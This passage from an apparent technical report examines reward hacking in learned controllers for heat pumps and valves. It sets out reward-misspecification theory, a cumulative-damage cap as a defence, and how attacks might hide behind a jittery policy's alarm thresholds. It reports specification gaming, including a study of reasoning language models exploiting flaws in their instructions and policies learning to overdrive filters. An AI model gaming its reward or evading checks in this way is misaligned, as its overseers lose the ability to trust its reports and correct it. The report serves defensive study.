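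In an example from Skalse and colleagues, cleaning each of three rooms is worth 1 point. A reward that omits one room is unhackable, but a reward that omits two is hackable, because the robot would rather clean the one remaining room than the other two. The example suggests that, roughly, leaving items out of a reward is safe only if together they matter less than any one item that remains. A reward that includes comfort or tracking error but omits wear can't meet this condition, because comfort and tracking error vary continuously. However little wear a compressor start causes, some gain in comfort is too small to justify it, and a reward without a wear term would still favor the start. Skalse and colleagues also prove that if policies may choose commands at random in any proportion, two rewards are always hackable unless they rank every policy in the same way or one of them values all policies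 equally.

This is a strict standard, because it counts pairs of policies that training might never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead requires the proxy and the true reward to be correlated under a base policy, and defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy so that the true reward falls below the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The *Correlated Proxies* definition suits a learned controller that replaces an existing one, which can serve as the base policy.

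In the cold period of the heat-pump study, each extra start by the PPO policy saved about €1.20 in electricity and discomfort, if the reward counted the whole house's electricity. The policy would therefore have been worse than the standard controller only if each start did more than about €1.20 of damage, which means a €2,000 compressor would have to fail after fewer than about 1,700 starts. So cycling more than the standard controller is not enough to show that a reward has failed.

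*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty rewards by the kind of mistake. A misweighted reward includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions, as when Neuroflight's movement penalty was tiny beside its throttle bonus. An ontological error replaces the intended quantity with a different one, as when a compressor is counted as running whenever its command exceeds 0.1%. The paper also puts rewards that entirely ignore a cost in this category, so it would include a missing wear term. An error of scope measures the right thing over too small an area, as when a wear term covers the compressor but not the pump that runs with it.

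In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, which used the video game Riverraid, the true reward was for keeping a plane alive while moving smoothly, but the training reward penalized rough movement too little. As training continued, the true reward rose and then fell. In a traffic simulation where the true reward also penalized acceleration, letting a car choose its acceleration more finely lowered the true reward and left the training reward about the same. These results suggest that a better learner can make the machine behave worse when the reward is faulty. If the fault is in the learning, as in the tracking task, a better learner should remove the oscillation. But Pan and colleagues list only five of their nine faulty rewards as lowering the true reward. Underpenalized movement in Riverraid is not among the five, presumably because their main test was of larger networks, which did not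 cause the drop.

### How an attacker differs from a rough policy

A valve's packing wears at the same rate whether or not anyone intended the movement. Intent does affect the response. An owner who finds an intruder has to secure the system, preserve evidence and look for other changes. If the cause is a jittery policy, the owner mainly needs a better one.

An attacker can also adapt to a new alarm by looking for damage that doesn't trigger it, while a policy with fixed weights keeps sending the same commands in the same situations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes models that learn to exploit a faulty reward during training from models that exploit flaws in their instructions during use, and tests reasoning models, a type of language model, for the second behaviour. An ordinary valve policy can only do the first, because its network turns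 an observation into a command and doesn't search for loopholes while it runs. Retraining allows some adaptation, since a policy trained through a filter can learn to overdrive it with exaggerated commands. The policy learns this because those commands earn reward, and the damage is incidental.

An attacker can choose when to cause the damage, for example when a failure would be most expensive or when nobody is watching. Without an attacker, the timing of a policy's rough periods depends on its observations. These periods may coincide with heavy load or noisy sensors, but an engineer can often reproduce those conditions in a simulator.

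The wear from a policy is best estimated from its behaviour over many ordinary days, but the wear an attacker could cause depends on the worst sequence of commands that the limits accept, even if no policy has ever sent anything like it. For example, if a policy moves a valve by 200 points a day, an engineer can't infer from that how far an attacker could move it within the limits.

The two cases also have different remedies. The owner of a rough policy can change the reward, retrain the network or switch back to the old controller. An attacker will not cooperate, so the owner can only remove the attacker's access or limit the commands the equipment will accept.

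### Sorting the defences

| Defence | Against a rough policy | Against someone who can send commands directly |
|---|---|---|
| Movement penalty or wear term | Reduces movement if well weighted | No effect |
| Smoothness regularisation | Reduces jitter, may miss starts | No effect |
| Authentication and approved-source lists | No effect | Can prevent access |
| Rate limit or low-pass filter | Reduces abruptness, may leave travel | Same, if the commands pass through it |
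| Minimum run and rest times | Cap the number of starts | Same, if enforced in the equipment |
| Limit on cumulative damage | Caps the estimated damage | Same, if the attacker can't change it |

Smoothness training gives some protection against an attacker who can alter only the sensor readings, because the policy still issues the commands and a smoother policy reacts less to altered readings. The training doesn't help if the attacker can bypass the policy and send commands directly.

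The measures that MITRE lists against repeated writes include authenticating messages between devices, dividing the network into segments and allowing only approved connections. A jittery policy passes all of these checks because it is an approved source. MITRE also suggests blocking a device that makes too many connections, which could stop a policy that sends commands unusually often, but not one that sends a single extreme command in each normal cycle.

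A limit on cumulative damage addresses both problems. In one simple design, each actuator has an allowance $B_t$ that grows by $b$ per step up to a maximum $B_{\max}$. A command with estimated damage $d_t$ goes through only if $d_t \le B_t$, and then

$$B_{t+1} = \min\big(B_{\max},\; B_t + b - d_t\big)$$

A refused command does no damage, so $d_t$ is zero for that step. Summing $d_t$ shows that the total damage over any $N$ steps cannot exceed $B_{\max} + Nb$, regardless of the commands or who sends them.

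For a valve whose packing wears with travel, $d_t$ could be the distance moved. If the allowance grows by 1 point per five-minute step, up to a maximum of 200, Signal A from the section on measuring movement, which opens the valve once a day and closes it half a day later, passes unchanged. Signal B, the small tremor, uses 2 points per step and exhausts the allowance in about 17 hours, after which its average travel falls to 288 points a day or less. Signal C makes two full strokes, and the next can occur only about seven hours later.

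That wait could leave a room too hot or a process out of control. The limit therefore needs a fallback, such as handing the valve to a slow conventional controller, and a reserve for emergency shutdown. Otherwise an attacker could cause these failures by using up the allowance.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, shows why a cap differs from a penalty. A simulated robot had to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but its reward came from a sensor that could not see dirt under a rug. The trained robot covered two pieces and delivered none. Osei then defined a cost of 1 for each covered piece and for a piece that the robot was still carrying at the end, and proved that in every run

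$$\text{sensor reward} = \text{true reward} + \text{cost}$$

where both rewards are totals for the run. If a hard cap keeps the cost at or below $K$, the true reward is certain to be no more than $K$ below the sensor reward.

The experiment used a penalty instead of a cap. The penalized robot covered nothing and delivered two pieces, but it finished the run still carrying a third, so the penalty had not ruled out the behaviour. The robot had also trained for longer and with demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

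Osei's guarantee is exact because the cost measures the gap exactly, whereas a damage limit guarantees only that the estimated damage stays below the cap. If the estimate is based on travel but the damage comes from heat, the limit may do nothing. In some blade bearings, it could even cause harm by discouraging the large movements that restore the grease.

The limit must also be placed where neither the policy nor an intruder can bypass or change it. In the hotel controller from Ali and colleagues, the rate limit runs in the software that hosts the policy, so a command that reached the valve by another route would bypass it. A counter in the valve's own drive, based on the valve's measured position, would cover both routes.

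### Could a rough policy hide deliberate misuse?

A jittery policy could plausibly make an attack harder to notice. Suppose an alarm sounds when a valve's daily travel exceeds its usual average by three standard deviations. If a smooth policy averages 200 points a day with a standard deviation of 20, the alarm sounds at 260. If a rough policy averages 2,400 with a standard deviation of 240, the alarm sounds at 3,120, so 700 extra points on an average day would not trigger it. Operators who are used to a jittery valve may also be slower to investigate the cause.

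How much a jittery policy weakens attack detection depends on how engineers set the alarm. MITRE's *Detection of Brute Force I/O* (2025) recommends watching for commands that arrive much faster than the device's normal cycle. That threshold comes mostly from the hardware, so a jittery policy need not raise it. MITRE also recommends watching for values that change faster than they legitimately should. If engineers set that limit using records of a jittery policy, the alarm becomes less sensitive. Finally, MITRE advises suppressing alerts for activity that matches approved work, which avoids false alarms but may leave engineers unaware of the policy's own jitter.

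Slow wear is harder to attribute than sudden failure. *BALLAST* (2026), a defence for industrial control systems, treats gradual drift in equipment as a maintenance issue, not an attack. This is sensible because pumps and valves do wear out, but wear caused deliberately by an attacker could look the same. The paper does not test how its alarm for false data behaves when equipment really degrades.

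Physical measurements alone may not show whether a fault or an attack caused the damage. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, argue that methods based on these measurements are limited by noise and by the small number of recorded attacks. Their method traces how the control software turns measured values into commands, and checks the result against the logs. They tried it on five cases from systems that manage solar panels, batteries and similar equipment. The cases included faults, false data, corrupted memory, and one designed to show when the method identifies the wrong cause. They warn that operators who mistake an attack for a fault may repair the equipment and leave the system open to the attacker.

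None of these studies involved a rough learned policy, so they don't test the claim that one makes misuse harder to notice. A learned policy may also make misuse easier to notice, because a policy with fixed weights and no randomness always gives the same command for the same inputs. If the plant records those inputs, an engineer can run them through the policy again and compare the results with the commands the actuator received. Any difference that the filters and limits don't explain points to another source or a fault in transmission. This check is harder with a human operator, who might have moved the valve for many reasons. The check would miss an attacker who had falsified the sensor readings or tampered with the policy's training. For a policy that learns every night, like the hotel's, the plant would also have to keep each night's version.
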